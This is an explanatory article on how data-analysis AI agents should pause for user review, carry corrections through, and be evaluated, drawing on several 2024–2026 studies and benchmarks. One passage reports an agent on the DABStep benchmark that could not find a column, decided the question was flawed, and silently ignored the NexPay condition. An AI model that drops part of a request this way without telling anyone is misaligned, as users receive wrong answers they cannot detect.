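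Questions during a run can also be annoying. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines posts by people who use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. One user had a standing rule that "nothing sends without a human" and otherwise left the agent alone. Another complained that the agent kept interrupting to ask permission for things they had already told it to do. Users in these posts accepted checks before or after a run more readily than questions in the middle. An agent that sends messages has an obvious moment to stop, just before it sends one, but an analysis has no equivalent moment when a wrong assumption takes effect.

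Requests for permission to run code, such as those in Databricks' Genie Code, are especially poor places to stop an analysis because they take the user's attention without showing any results.

### What stopping costs

Suppose the user needs 4 minutes to review each of the six stages. Each time the agent hands back control, the user loses another minute remembering where things stood. The only likely mistake is in stage 2, where the agent cleans the data and decides what the zeros mean.

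Reviewing a complete report takes 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 minutes. If stage 2 is wrong, the agent has to redo stages 2 to 6. Reviewing those again takes 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 minutes, which brings the total to 46 minutes.

Stopping after every stage takes 6 × (4 + 1) = 30 minutes. If stage 2 is wrong, the user catches it before the agent builds on it. They then review only the corrected stage, which adds 5 minutes and brings the total to 35.

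| | No error | Error in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete report | 25 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Stop after every stage | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| One stop, after stage 2 | 26 minutes | 31 minutes |

If *p* is the chance of an error, a complete report takes an average of 25 + 21*p* minutes, and stopping after every stage takes an average of 30 + 5*p* minutes. Stopping after every stage therefore saves time when *p* is above about 31%.

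Stopping once, after stage 2, works better than stopping after every stage, whether or not there is an error. It also works better than the complete report when the chance of an error exceeds about 6%. But the agent or the user has to know in advance that stage 2 is the risky one. If one error is equally likely to occur in any of the six stages, stopping after every stage works better than the complete report only when the chance of an error exceeds 50%, because late errors leave less work to redo.

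The time it takes to hand back control also matters. A user who has moved on to other work could easily need more than a minute to return to the analysis. If each hand-back takes 3.2 minutes, stopping after every stage takes as long as a complete report, even if stage 2 is certain to be wrong. If hand-backs take longer than that, stopping after every stage never saves time.

These figures all assume that the user catches the error whether or not the agent stops. If users instead catch 60% of errors in a complete report and 80% at a stop, and a missed error later wastes 10 hours, stopping every time saves time on average when the chance of an error is above about 4%. If they catch 60% either way, that threshold rises to 52%. The value of stopping therefore depends heavily on whether it helps people notice errors.

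### A controlled experiment

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. They compared a conversational baseline similar to ChatGPT with their own two interfaces, Phasewise and Stepwise, which let users edit the assumptions. The baseline attempted the whole task at once, and users corrected it with follow-up prompts. Phasewise stopped after each of its three phases, and Stepwise stopped within each small goal.

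Eighteen people proficient in Python each completed two tasks with every system, making 108 task episodes. Each task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. For example, to find the films with the highest return on investment, it had to clean the budgets and calculate missing revenues from other columns. The researchers had run every task ten times on each system to make sure the AI always failed.

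Participants knew they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. When they thought they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and offered at most two hints if problems remained. Participants had 15 minutes per task.

| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |
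| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |

Neither the times nor the numbers of hints differed significantly. Seven tasks were incomplete, too few for a statistical comparison, and one participant accounted for three of them.

Participants reported feeling more in control with the new interfaces, Stepwise and Phasewise, and found it easier to check the AI's work and to intervene when it went wrong. They did not find it significantly easier to steer the AI towards the solution they wanted, or feel significantly more successful.

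In 31 of the 108 episodes (29%), participants declared success while errors remained, so in ordinary use they would have left with a wrong answer. The participants were experienced programmers who had been warned to expect mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence that people liked having more control, but it doesn't show whether stopping helped them get correct answers. Participants needed 38% fewer hints with Stepwise than with the baseline. The difference was only five hints, which could easily be due to chance. The high completion rates are weak evidence of how well participants would have done unaided, because the experimenter pointed out the remaining problems.

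The experiment also can't isolate the effect of stopping, because Stepwise and Phasewise let users edit assumptions, edit code, and ask side questions, none of which the baseline allowed. But the baseline listed its assumptions and let users inspect the code and intermediate tables, so it was more transparent than many finished reports.

Stopping saved no time in the experiment, even though every task was certain to go wrong. But the tasks were short, and the AI could redo an entire solution quickly. The calculation above favors stops when an early error spoils a lot of later work, which the experiment didn't test. Its tasks also had fixed questions and correct answers, so it can't show whether stops help users refine their goals. The times are only a rough guide because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

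Participants' comments suggest that small steps have both benefits and risks. One said that Stepwise made them "think of edge cases along the way". Another felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected every step. Validating less could be a mistake if the steps look right separately but don't fit together. For example, a join might duplicate some customers, and a correct formula for the average would then count them twice. Four participants disliked not knowing what Stepwise would do next, and several people preferred to see a result before deciding what to change.

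### Choosing a few stops

The calculation suggests that one well-placed stop can be better than either extreme. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a similar model that places stops to minimize total expected time. They based it on a study of eight people supervising agents on tasks such as booking travel and entering invoices in a spreadsheet. When a result was wrong, participants usually reviewed the agent's history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work.

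Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. The researchers then asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either at intermediate stops chosen by the model or only at the end. With intermediate stops, tasks took 13.54% less time, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

This supports the reasoning behind the calculation, but the tasks did not involve data analysis. A user can often see in a screenshot that an agent has booked the wrong hotel, but may not notice that a correctly calculated average includes skipped questions.

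A study of automated research also supports using a small number of stops. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The study compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine learning topics, including a mode with no human input and one that required approval at every stage. Targeted involvement at important decisions, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment, consistently did better than either.

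In a data analysis, the equivalent decisions would probably come after the agent has cleaned the data and defined the main measure. The user can still change them easily at that point, and almost all the later work depends on them.

AutoResearchClaw can also decide when to pause. Its SmartPause feature estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and pauses when the estimate passes a threshold. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has overridden it before, and less often where the researcher has usually approved its work.

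This should reduce needless interruptions, but approval doesn't always mean someone has checked the work. A user who clicks through the cleaning stage without reading it will teach the system to stop there less often. Like REVOIR, SmartPause can't respond to an interpretation of the data it has never considered. A fixed stop after cleaning avoids both problems, though some of the reviews will be unnecessary.

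### When the agent checks itself

An agent could also review each stage without involving the user. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by giving different jobs to several language-model agents. The system first writes and runs code to describe each data file. A planner then proposes the first step, and a coder turns it into code, which the system runs. A verifier checks the request, the plan, the code and its output, and labels the plan "sufficient" or "insufficient".

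If DS-STAR's verifier finds the plan insufficient, another agent decides whether the plan needs an extra step or contains a mistake. If the third of five steps is wrong, DS-STAR discards steps three to five and plans again from step three. The process ends when the verifier accepts the plan or after 20 rounds.

These checks improve the results. Nam and colleagues tested DS-STAR on DABStep, a set of 450 questions about payment data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DS-STAR answered 45.24% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 12.70% for the model alone. When the system wrote the whole plan at once and accepted it if the code ran, the score fell to 34.66%. DS-STAR averaged about three minutes and 23 cents per task on a sample of ten tasks.

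But more than half of its answers to the hard questions were still wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but more checks of this kind can't supply information missing from the request and the files. In the spending survey, the verifier could confirm that the code averages spending by region, but not what the zeros mean.

The verifier also seems to help mainly by judging the plan. When the researchers stopped showing it the code and output, the score on hard questions fell only slightly, to 43.92%. An analyst who looks through the tables, like the one who noticed the missing "Nivea Men" brand, does a different kind of check.

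An agent can solve some problems without asking the user. One DABStep question concerned a merchant's "NexPay" transactions. DS-STAR examined the files and identified NexPay as a card scheme. A competing agent could not find a suitable column, so it wrote in a code comment that it would assume the question was flawed, and ignored the NexPay condition. Asking the user would have wasted their time, because the answer was already in the data.

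DS-STAR+, an extended version of DS-STAR, handles open-ended requests such as "Write a report based on the data." It generates its own questions, answers them, drafts a report, checks it for gaps and generates more questions. This resembles the cycle of exploratory data analysis, but without the user. A language model rated DS-STAR+'s reports above those of DeepAnalyze-8B, a smaller specialized model, in over 88% of comparisons. That result doesn't show whether a particular user would have wanted to pursue those questions. Nam and colleagues describe the system as fully automated and suggest adding a human expert in future work.

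### Short turns for exploration

In exploratory work, involving the user is often part of the purpose. Posit's developers said in their June 2026 talk that if an agent has done a lot of work but the user has learned nothing about the data, the analysis arguably hasn't been done.

Posit had built this idea into Databot, an exploratory data analysis agent it released in August 2025. *Introducing Databot* (Altman, 2025) describes a four-step loop: write, execute, analyze and regroup. Databot writes R or Python code, runs it, and comments on the output. It then regroups by suggesting three to five next steps and waits for the user to choose one or type something else.

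For example, when Databot looked at data on the Titanic's passengers, it suggested comparing survival by title and by family size. In the spending survey, it might count the values in each column, point out North's zeros and suggest investigating them. The user could then explain what the zeros mean before the agent calculates any regional averages.

Databot could repeat the loop if the next step was obvious, but Posit limited how many tool calls (actions such as running code) it could make before it had to summarize its progress and check in with the user. How long it ran also depended on the model. Altman advised against using Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it tended to do far too much work before returning control to the user.

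A limit on tool calls is simple to enforce, but an agent could stay within it and still make several important assumptions before it stops. One call can remove rows, fill in missing values and redefine the main measure, while ten others may only display columns.

A possible drawback is that users can follow the suggestions without questioning the previous step, as with the suggestions ChatGPT gave to novices. Databot's intended users were better prepared for this because Posit aimed it at experienced R and Python programmers, who could read the code in each turn and were supposed to review the important parts.

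Posit later replaced Databot because its scope was too narrow. Exploring data often leads to other work, such as writing a cleaning script or building an interactive app, and Databot did that work badly. Users had to take what they had learned to a separate coding agent, Positron Assistant. Posit had built two agents partly because it thought Databot's loop was fundamentally different from ordinary coding work. When it combined them, it found that the difference mattered less than it had seemed.

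The replacement, Posit Assistant, grew out of Databot. It stops often when a request seems open-ended and can work longer on a defined task. According to Posit, it became the default assistant in Positron, the company's data science editor, with the 2026.07 release.

The developers contrast their agent, which works in short turns, with one that explores a dataset for 10 minutes and then hands over everything at once. The longer-running agent may produce work the user can't follow, hide what it is unsure about, or settle questions that it should have asked the user. The developers base this reasoning on experience with their own products and don't report an experiment comparing short and long turns.

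To vary how far it runs, the agent also has to recognize what kind of task it has. A café owner's question about the average price of a cup sounds like a defined task, even if the owner is really wondering whether to charge more. The user can help by saying at the start how far the agent should go before it stops.

### Redirecting a long run

If an analysis has many branches, a user may want to influence it without approving every turn. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for this. One agent plans several analyses, and others carry them out in parallel. The user sees them on a timeline, where a card for each plan shows its progress and later a summary of its findings. Lines across the timeline show which data columns each finding involves. The user can open a finding to see the code, charts and output behind it.

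Users can redirect the analysis by selecting an item on the timeline. "Focus" gives a finding or column more attention in later planning, "Ignore" gives it less, and "Elaborate" requests a deeper explanation of a finding. These commands do not interrupt work already running. Users can also create their own plans, and launch, pause, modify or end individual plans while the others continue.

One analyst used AdaLens to investigate "hot_degree", a column of unclear meaning in a Twitter dataset. Two plans appeared, and the analyst paused both to read them. The analyst then ended the one that covered categories and true-or-false values, and let the other run on the numerical columns. The results showed that hot_degree was most closely related to how much an account had posted, followed by its media and follower counts. While the main analysis was still running, the analyst added a plan to build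 a formula from those three columns. The formula explained about 95% of the variation in hot_degree.

Another analyst explored data from a single basketball game. They told AdaLens to ignore two columns about the ball's position, then focused on a finding about blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James. When AdaLens reported that these were more common in the first period than the third, the analyst asked it to explain why. But two players are unlikely to be involved in many blocked shots in one game, so the analyst may have been pursuing a chance pattern, which is a risk with any tool that makes it easy to follow up on findings.

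Liu and colleagues also tested AdaLens with 12 students, who spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring freely. The students gave it an average of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. This score is very high, but it does not measure correctness, and someone who finds AdaLens easy to use could still accept a conclusion based on a misread zero.

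The study did not compare AdaLens with another system. All 12 participants thought it would be better than a chat interface for long analyses, but they were relying on their memories of other tools. Their behavior during free exploration is more informative, since 11 of them went back to earlier findings and examined the columns or evidence behind them. However, the sessions were much shorter than the long runs AdaLens is meant for, and the study did not measure whether this inspection helped anyone find an error.

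Two participants said they had to keep up with the agent to steer it well. Zhou, Roy and colleagues found a similar problem with an agent that let users take control at any time. Six of their eight participants said they were still unsure when to check its work. If users look away while the agent is cleaning the data, they miss the chance to redirect it, and the run becomes much like a one-shot report.

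Pausing one plan without stopping the others could reduce this problem. In AdaLens, the user has to notice that a plan needs pausing. An agent could instead ask what the zeros mean, pause only the work that depends on them, and continue with the rest. A user who came back an hour later would find most of the analysis finished and one question to answer.

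## Carrying corrections through to the final report

Users sometimes correct a choice after the agent has used it in later results. Suppose the survey manager confirms that North's two zeros are skipped questions after the agent has compared the regions in the spending survey. The agent has to find every result that depended on the zeros, mark those results as invalid, recompute them and show the user what changed.

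### What one changed rule affects

Suppose the agent's cleaning rule kept the zeros as real spending. The agent then calculated the mean in each region and regressed spending on age for North's five customers, who are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 years old. The two oldest have the zeros. It also counted the responses, using the raw rows instead of the cleaned column.

These links form a dependency graph, which connects each result to whatever the agent used to produce it:

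| Result | What it uses | Zeros kept | Zeros left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of responses | Raw rows | 10 | 10 |
| Mean in North | Cleaned spending | 7.2 | 12 |
| Mean in South | Cleaned spending | 9 | 9 |
| Region with the higher mean | Both means | South | North |
| Change in North's spending per 10 years of age | Cleaned spending and age | −3.2 | +2 |

The agent finds what a new rule affects by following the links forward from that rule. They lead to both means, the comparison between them and the regression, but not to the count, which can stay as it is. South's mean is invalid until the agent recomputes it, even though the result is 9 again.

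The count stays the same only because of how the agent defined "responses". If the word meant people who answered the spending question, the count would depend on the rule too, and would fall from 10 to 8.

Charts and sentences belong in the graph as well. The claim that customers in South spend 25% more is now wrong, even if the agent has corrected the table above it. The user may also have asked why older customers in North spend less, and that question no longer has a basis. A program can trace a column through the code, but it can't connect the user's question to the regression unless the agent recorded which result prompted the question.

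### Why people avoid early corrections

In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, some participants avoided correcting early choices because they would lose later work. Stepwise and Phasewise generated each part of the analysis from the parts before it, so an early edit made the system regenerate everything that followed. The regenerated code did not include any edits participants had already made to those later parts. One participant didn't want to change an early step because "everything underneath it will drop." Another worried about having to reread everything after a small change.

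When a user submitted an early edit, the system kept the previous version as a branch, which the user could open in a separate tab. But it did not copy the later edits into the new version, so the user had to make them again. The undo button worked only on edits the user had not yet submitted.

The researchers don't report how often people held back for this reason. Still, it is a serious problem for staged analysis, because early choices usually affect the most results, so they are the most important to correct. One participant suggested that the system highlight the parts an edit had invalidated instead of regenerating them.

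### Ways to carry a correction through

| Mechanism | What happens to later work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | The agent produces all of it again | It takes longer, and other choices may change |
| Recompute affected results | Unaffected results stay as they are | A missing link leaves an old result in place |
| Branch | The old version stays beside the new one | Later edits may exist only in the old version |
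| Undo | The analysis returns to an earlier point | Good work disappears along with the mistake |
| Flag without regenerating | Everything stays, with warnings on invalid results | Someone may use a flagged number |

Rerunning everything is safest when the agent runs the same saved code with one rule changed. If the agent rewrites the analysis, the new version may use a different method or metric, and the user can't tell which differences in the results come from the correction. For a small survey, running all the saved code takes seconds, so there is little reason to work out which parts to skip.

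*Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a system built around a dependency graph in which each node is an operation, such as loading a file or joining two tables. BobFlow stores the result of every operation, so after a change it can reuse the results that are still valid. It also saves a version of the graph each time the agent acts. A user can comment on an old version, and the agent starts a new branch from there.

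In the paper's example, an analyst asks for the average rating of each film genre. About 20% of the ratings are missing, and the agent leaves them out. The analyst finds the step that did this and tells the agent to count missing ratings as zero. The agent changes that step in a new branch and redoes the analysis from there. The genres' average ratings fall by 0.6.

BobFlow carries the correction through, but counting missing ratings as zeros is doubtful, because a missing rating doesn't mean that someone gave the film a zero. If 20% of ratings are missing, this rule lowers an average of 3 to 2.4, whatever people thought of the films. A dependency graph can keep results consistent with a rule without showing whether the rule is right.

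Bai and colleagues also tested BobFlow on 104 data-science tasks. With GPT-5.2, it got 79.1% right and cost slightly less than an agent that wrote scripts, which got 68.3% right. The test measured accuracy on complete tasks, so it provides little evidence of how well BobFlow handles corrections.

An agent can combine these mechanisms. It can rerun saved code automatically and keep the old version in a branch. If a correction conflicts with something the user edited or wrote, the agent can flag the conflict and let the user decide.

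### Testing agents over many turns

A correction is harder to carry through when the agent has to work out from a long conversation which definitions still apply. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 tasks containing 2,225 turns, or about 33 per task, where each turn is a new request with its own correct answer. The tasks cover education, business, geoscience, sports, social causes and online communities.

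The researchers started with public notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions and datasets. They converted a few into long tasks by hand, then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex convert the rest. Expert reviewers checked the tasks and the code behind the answers. The researchers also removed some reminders of earlier definitions from the requests, so agents had to keep track of those definitions themselves.

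On average, a turn depends directly on 2.9 earlier turns, the most distant of which is 11.3 turns back. In one task, the agent ranks countries as markets for Netflix. At turn 24, it has to take the top markets from turn 23 but score them as it did at turn 12, before a penalty changed the scores.

The requests change the analysis state in different ways. Agents did best when setting up a definition and worst when returning to an old one:

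| Type of request | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Define very active users as those with at least 10 sessions | 44.4% |
| Update | Use 20 sessions as the cutoff from now on | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | Recalculate this one result with a cutoff of 5 | 28.5% |
| Rollback | Return to the original definition | 22.2% |

Some turns combine several of these operations, for example by applying a revised measure to the original group of users. If a request doesn't change anything, the agent should keep using the latest definitions.

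Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score (48.45%), ahead of GPT-5.4 (43.50%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.56%), Kimi K2.6 (39.72%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (31.97%). An answer counted only if every number the question asked for was correct.

Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Conversation length may not explain the whole drop, because later turns can also depend on more results from earlier turns. Rollbacks have a similar disadvantage, since an agent can return to an old definition only after the task has replaced it.

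The user in these tasks never points out a mistake, so an error the agent makes in turn 3 can carry through the next 30 turns. The scores therefore show how errors build up when nobody intervenes. In a staged analysis, the user might catch the error at a stopping point.

### How agents lose track

Xu and colleagues used Codex to classify 3,207 wrong answers. Between 52% and 69%, depending on the model, came from problems with long conversations rather than ordinary mistakes in coding, planning or statistics. The most common of these problems was a cascade error, where the agent handled the current request properly but used an earlier result that was wrong. Agents also often chose the wrong version of a definition or result. Forgetting an earlier instruction altogether was less common. People who classified 200 of the answers without seeing Codex's labels agreed with those labels 81.5% of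 the time.

A longer memory would therefore solve only part of the problem. An agent may have both the old and new cutoffs in its context and still use the wrong one.

Taking more steps didn't reliably improve scores either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 170 steps per task and GPT-5.4 about 69, yet GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. As tasks went on, agents took fewer steps per turn, which may have left them fewer chances to notice that an earlier result was wrong.

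The harness affected scores somewhat. On a sample of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.55% in Codex with high reasoning effort and 56.98% in the simpler setup the researchers used for the main test.

In another experiment, the researchers cleared GPT-5.4's saved variables and tables once during each task but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. Results improved slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and got much worse where it had been doing well. Some of this pattern could be chance, because the researchers grouped tasks by their scores in the first run, and unusually low scores tend to rise in a second run while unusually high ones tend to fall. Still, the experiment suggests that starting from a clean session can remove old errors if the agent can reliably rebuild the correct results, which is much easier from saved code than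 from a long conversation.

### StateGuard

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem in *StateGuard* by adding a second model. The main agent still does the analysis, while a small model trained to track its work maintains a graph of analysis states.

Each state records the current question and its constraints, the variables used, the conclusions and the links to earlier states. Every variable has a version, so averages calculated before and after a correction are distinct. A link can show that a state continues an earlier state, branches from it, combines several earlier states or invalidates an assumption. When an assumption changes, the old state stays in the record, but the new branch doesn't inherit the old state's result.

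In one example, the task revises a company's cost of goods sold. An ordinary agent keeps using results based on the old cost, so its final estimate of the return on an investment is wrong. StateGuard links the revision to the earlier state, identifies the affected results and prompts the agent to recompute them.

On LongDS-Bench, StateGuard selects the relevant earlier states before each turn and gives the agent a summary of them. After the turn, it checks the new state against the request, the code and the output, and can run small tests of its own. It saves the state if it finds no problem.

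If StateGuard finds clear evidence of an error, it flags the variable or conclusion that looks wrong and gives the reason, without supplying the answer. A stronger intervention also deletes the invalid variables so the agent can't reuse them by accident. If repeated attempts fail, the system can return to an earlier valid state. Training penalized needless repairs more heavily than missed errors, which makes StateGuard less likely to intervene.

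StateGuard raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score on LongDS-Bench from 44.53% to 54.05%. Counted over all turns, the gain was 9.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 14.13). StateGuard also raised GPT-5.5's score from 47.14% to 54.12% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 44.33% to 53.16%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's starting score is much higher than the 31.97% that Xu and colleagues reported for the same model and benchmark. That difference is larger than StateGuard's gain, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The comparison within the StateGuard paper is fairer because both versions used the same main agent and step limit.

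StateGuard did not help everywhere. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 350 turns went from wrong to right, but 140 went from right to wrong. Scores rose on 35 tasks, fell on 23 and stayed the same on 10.

Most of the benefit probably came from reminders, since 1,827 of the 1,863 messages StateGuard sent were summaries of earlier states and only 36 pointed out errors. The form of the record also affected the score. Without special training, the small model raised the score to 47.50% when it had to keep structured states, but when it could write free-form notes, the score was 43.16%, slightly below that of the main agent alone.

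Errors still spread with StateGuard, where a turn that depended on a wrong answer was 56.7 percentage points more likely to be wrong, compared with 62.6 points without it. The system also made an average of 134.5 calls to the small model per task. The main agent had to wait about 18 seconds for each call, which added roughly 41 minutes to a task of 33 turns.

### The report as an export

A staged analysis can still end in a complete report. By then, the user has settled the question and seen the main assumptions, so the agent can export the analysis they agreed on instead of starting a new one. Databot had an export command for this purpose.

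The export should identify the exact version of the data and contain, in order, the code that produced the final results. It should leave out abandoned charts and failed attempts but keep the record of assumptions, including the alternatives the user rejected. For the spending survey, that record would show that an earlier version counted the zeros as real spending and put South ahead.

The record matters most to people who weren't involved in the analysis. The user saw how the zeros changed the result, but a colleague who receives the report has seen none of the stages. For the colleague, the report is much like a one-shot report, except that someone has checked the important choices and recorded the reasons for them.

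The export should also include the record of how the question changed, because a tidy report can make an exploratory analysis look planned from the start.

Before exporting the report, the agent should run all the code from the beginning in an empty session. A notebook that has been open for hours may still hold a table from a deleted step, and later code may depend on it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also saw generated code overwrite its own variables, so users could inspect only the final version. A clean run exposes missing steps. If the report takes its numbers directly from that run, the agent can't accidentally leave an old figure in the text.

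### Fixed reports and reports that readers can filter

Some automated systems focus mainly on the final document. *A2P-Vis* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a dataset into a report without stopping for the user. The pipeline summarizes the columns, proposes chart topics and writes the plotting code. It repairs code that crashes and removes charts that look unreadable or meaningless.

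For each remaining chart, a language model writes five to seven possible insights. Each uses three sentences to give an observation, a plausible reason for it and a practical implication. Another step scores the insights for correctness, specificity, depth and usefulness, and keeps the best three. The pipeline then orders the topics, writes an introduction, transitions and a summary, and revises the draft.

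This could save a lot of work for someone who wants a readable overview. But the format calls for an explanation of every pattern, even one caused by a bad assumption. If the pipeline kept North's zeros, its report might give a reason why customers there spend less and recommend a discount. The final revision would improve the wording without changing the mean. Gan and colleagues report no test with users, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether readers would notice.

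*A Composable Agentic System for Automated Visual Data Reporting* (Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also produces a complete first report automatically, but lets readers explore it. Each chart is linked to a table of its data. For example, one chart compares research papers' downloads and citations. It originally shows neither conference nor year, but a reader can filter the table to a particular conference in the last five years, and the chart updates to match.

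The system also creates a notebook for each insight, with the code that prepared the data and drew the chart, so an analyst can inspect or change one insight without regenerating the whole report. Gyarmati and colleagues tried the system on eight datasets but, like Gan and colleagues, reported no user study.

Filtering lets readers answer some follow-up questions without going back to the agent. In the spending survey, a reader could remove the zeros and see North's mean rise. This works only if the report includes all the individual answers. A reader couldn't filter the data if the agent had exported only the two regional means, or restore the zeros if the agent had already deleted them. Filtering can also make the text beside the chart wrong, because the model wrote it before the reader changed anything. After removing the zeros, a reader could see a higher mean for North next to a sentence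 saying that South spends more.

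## Testing whether a staged agent serves users better

A test of whether a staged agent serves users better than a one-shot agent has to record how each agent affects the user as well as what it produces. Both agents can deliver the same table, but the staged agent may take more of the user's time or leave the user better able to explain where the numbers came from.

### What a final score leaves out

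Most benchmarks give an agent a complete question and compare its answer with a stored one. This measures how often the agent is right, but not how often users reach a wrong conclusion, which also depends on whether they notice the agent's mistakes.

Suppose a one-shot agent gets 80% of its reports right, and users catch one in ten of the wrong ones. They then rely on a wrong report 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of the time. A staged agent might get only 75% right without help, but if its users catch and correct half the mistakes, they rely on a wrong report 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5% of the time. A benchmark without users would rank the one-shot agent higher.

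If the question already contains everything the agent needs, pausing for the user mostly adds delay, so such a benchmark can't show much benefit from stopping. It also doesn't allow for goal refinement. If the café owner replaces the question about the price of a cup with a better question, the stored answer is still the average price.

The test must also score the final answer. If it scored only the conversation, an agent could do well by asking thoughtful questions even if it then misread the zeros.

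### Three measures of collaboration

Shen and colleagues propose collaborative effort scaling, which scores the work after every round instead of only at the end. A new round begins when control passes between the user and the agent.

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of tasks, uᵢ(k) is the score on task *i* after round *k*, and the sums are over all tasks.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
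|---|---|---|
| Overall utility | (1/N) Σ maxₖ uᵢ(k) | The best score in any round |
| Refinement gain | (1/N) Σ [maxₖ uᵢ(k) − uᵢ(fᵢ)] | How much the best score exceeds that of the first draft, which arrives in round fᵢ |
| Usability drop | (1/N) Σ [uᵢ(sᵢ) − uᵢ(Kᵢ)] | The difference between the score when an impatient user gives up, in round sᵢ, and the score in the last round, Kᵢ |

If an agent produces a draft in round 1 of a single task and scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70 over four rounds, its overall utility is 0.70 and its refinement gain is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A user who gives up after two rounds without progress leaves after round 3 with a draft that scores 0.50. The usability drop is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, a loss of about 29% of the final score.

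Each measure can mislead by itself. An agent that scored 0.50 in all four rounds would have no usability drop, because a user who left early would miss nothing. A large refinement gain may only mean that the first draft was poor. The gain also can't be negative, even if later changes made the work worse, because it uses the best round. Overall utility also relies on the best round, and a real user may not know which draft that was.

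### The travel-planning simulation

Shen and colleagues tried these measures on travel planning. GPT-4o played a user who had a list of preferences and constraints and asked for a trip, such as five days in Michigan starting from Omaha. The score combined how well the plan followed common sense with how well it met the user's constraints.

Each model first worked alone, then with the simulated user. In the one-stage setup, the agent could send the user a message whenever it chose its next action. The two-stage setup added a planning step, where the agent first decided whether to send a message, work on the task or wait. The October 2025 version of the paper reports these results:

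| Model and setup | Alone | First draft | Last round | Best round | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 34.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, one-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 20.8% |
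| GPT-4o, two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one-stage | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two-stage | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 30.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.617 alone to about 0.68 with a user. GPT-4o did not improve in the one-stage setup, where its best round scored 0.507, compared with 0.518 when it worked alone. It often got stuck repeating actions. GPT-4o's simulated user wrote about 5,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, compared with about 540 for Sonnet 4's, but the extra text did not raise GPT-4o's score.

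The planning step greatly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written poor first drafts in the one-stage setup, but it hardly changed Sonnet 4's best score. Sonnet 4 took longer to reach that score, which raised its usability drop from 20.6% to 34.9%, so an impatient user would have been better off without the planning step. The usability drop also rose for the other models.

The best-round scores probably overstate the benefit of collaboration. With the planning step, GPT-4o's best round (0.544) scored higher than GPT-4o working alone, but its last round (0.492) did not. To benefit, the user would have had to recognize the better draft and stop there.

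These results are weak evidence about data analysis because the task was travel planning, the users were simulated, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. A traveler can check a plan against a budget, but someone reading a table of averages can't see from it that zeros in the data stood for skipped questions. The abstract of the ACL 2026 version by Shen and colleagues repeats the general conclusion that agents often underperform over several turns, but gives no scores.

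### ConDABench

Data analysis has its own benchmarks with simulated users. *ConDABench*, by Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, has 1,420 problems built from 338 blog posts, notebooks, scientific papers and other sources that analyze public data. A language model extracted questions and answers from each source. In the paper's main example, an article reports almost no correlation between the ratings of low-budget horror films and their budgets (−0.1259). Neither the question nor the passage defines "low-budget".

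To find the missing definition, another model wrote code to answer the question without seeing the article's answer. A reviewer that had the answer gave hints until the code reproduced it. In this case, the code had to use a cutoff of $1 million. The researchers discarded about 41% of the original 2,398 questions because this process failed for them. Human experts then checked a sample of 275 problems and found that about 93% needed no correction.

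The simulated user answers the agent's questions from the code. If the agent asks what "low-budget" means, the user says $1 million. The user doesn't volunteer this, and the conversation ends as soon as the agent gives an answer, right or wrong. GPT-4o plays the user and grades the answer. It also grades the conversation on points such as whether the agent asked for clarification, explained its steps or repeated itself.

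OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model but scored only about 54% on the 103 problems whose code had been hardest to reconstruct. Longer conversations did not reliably produce better answers. GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as o3 and o4-mini but needed many more turns, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and scored lower. Dutta and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting better at solving problems with less interaction, not at sustaining long conversations.

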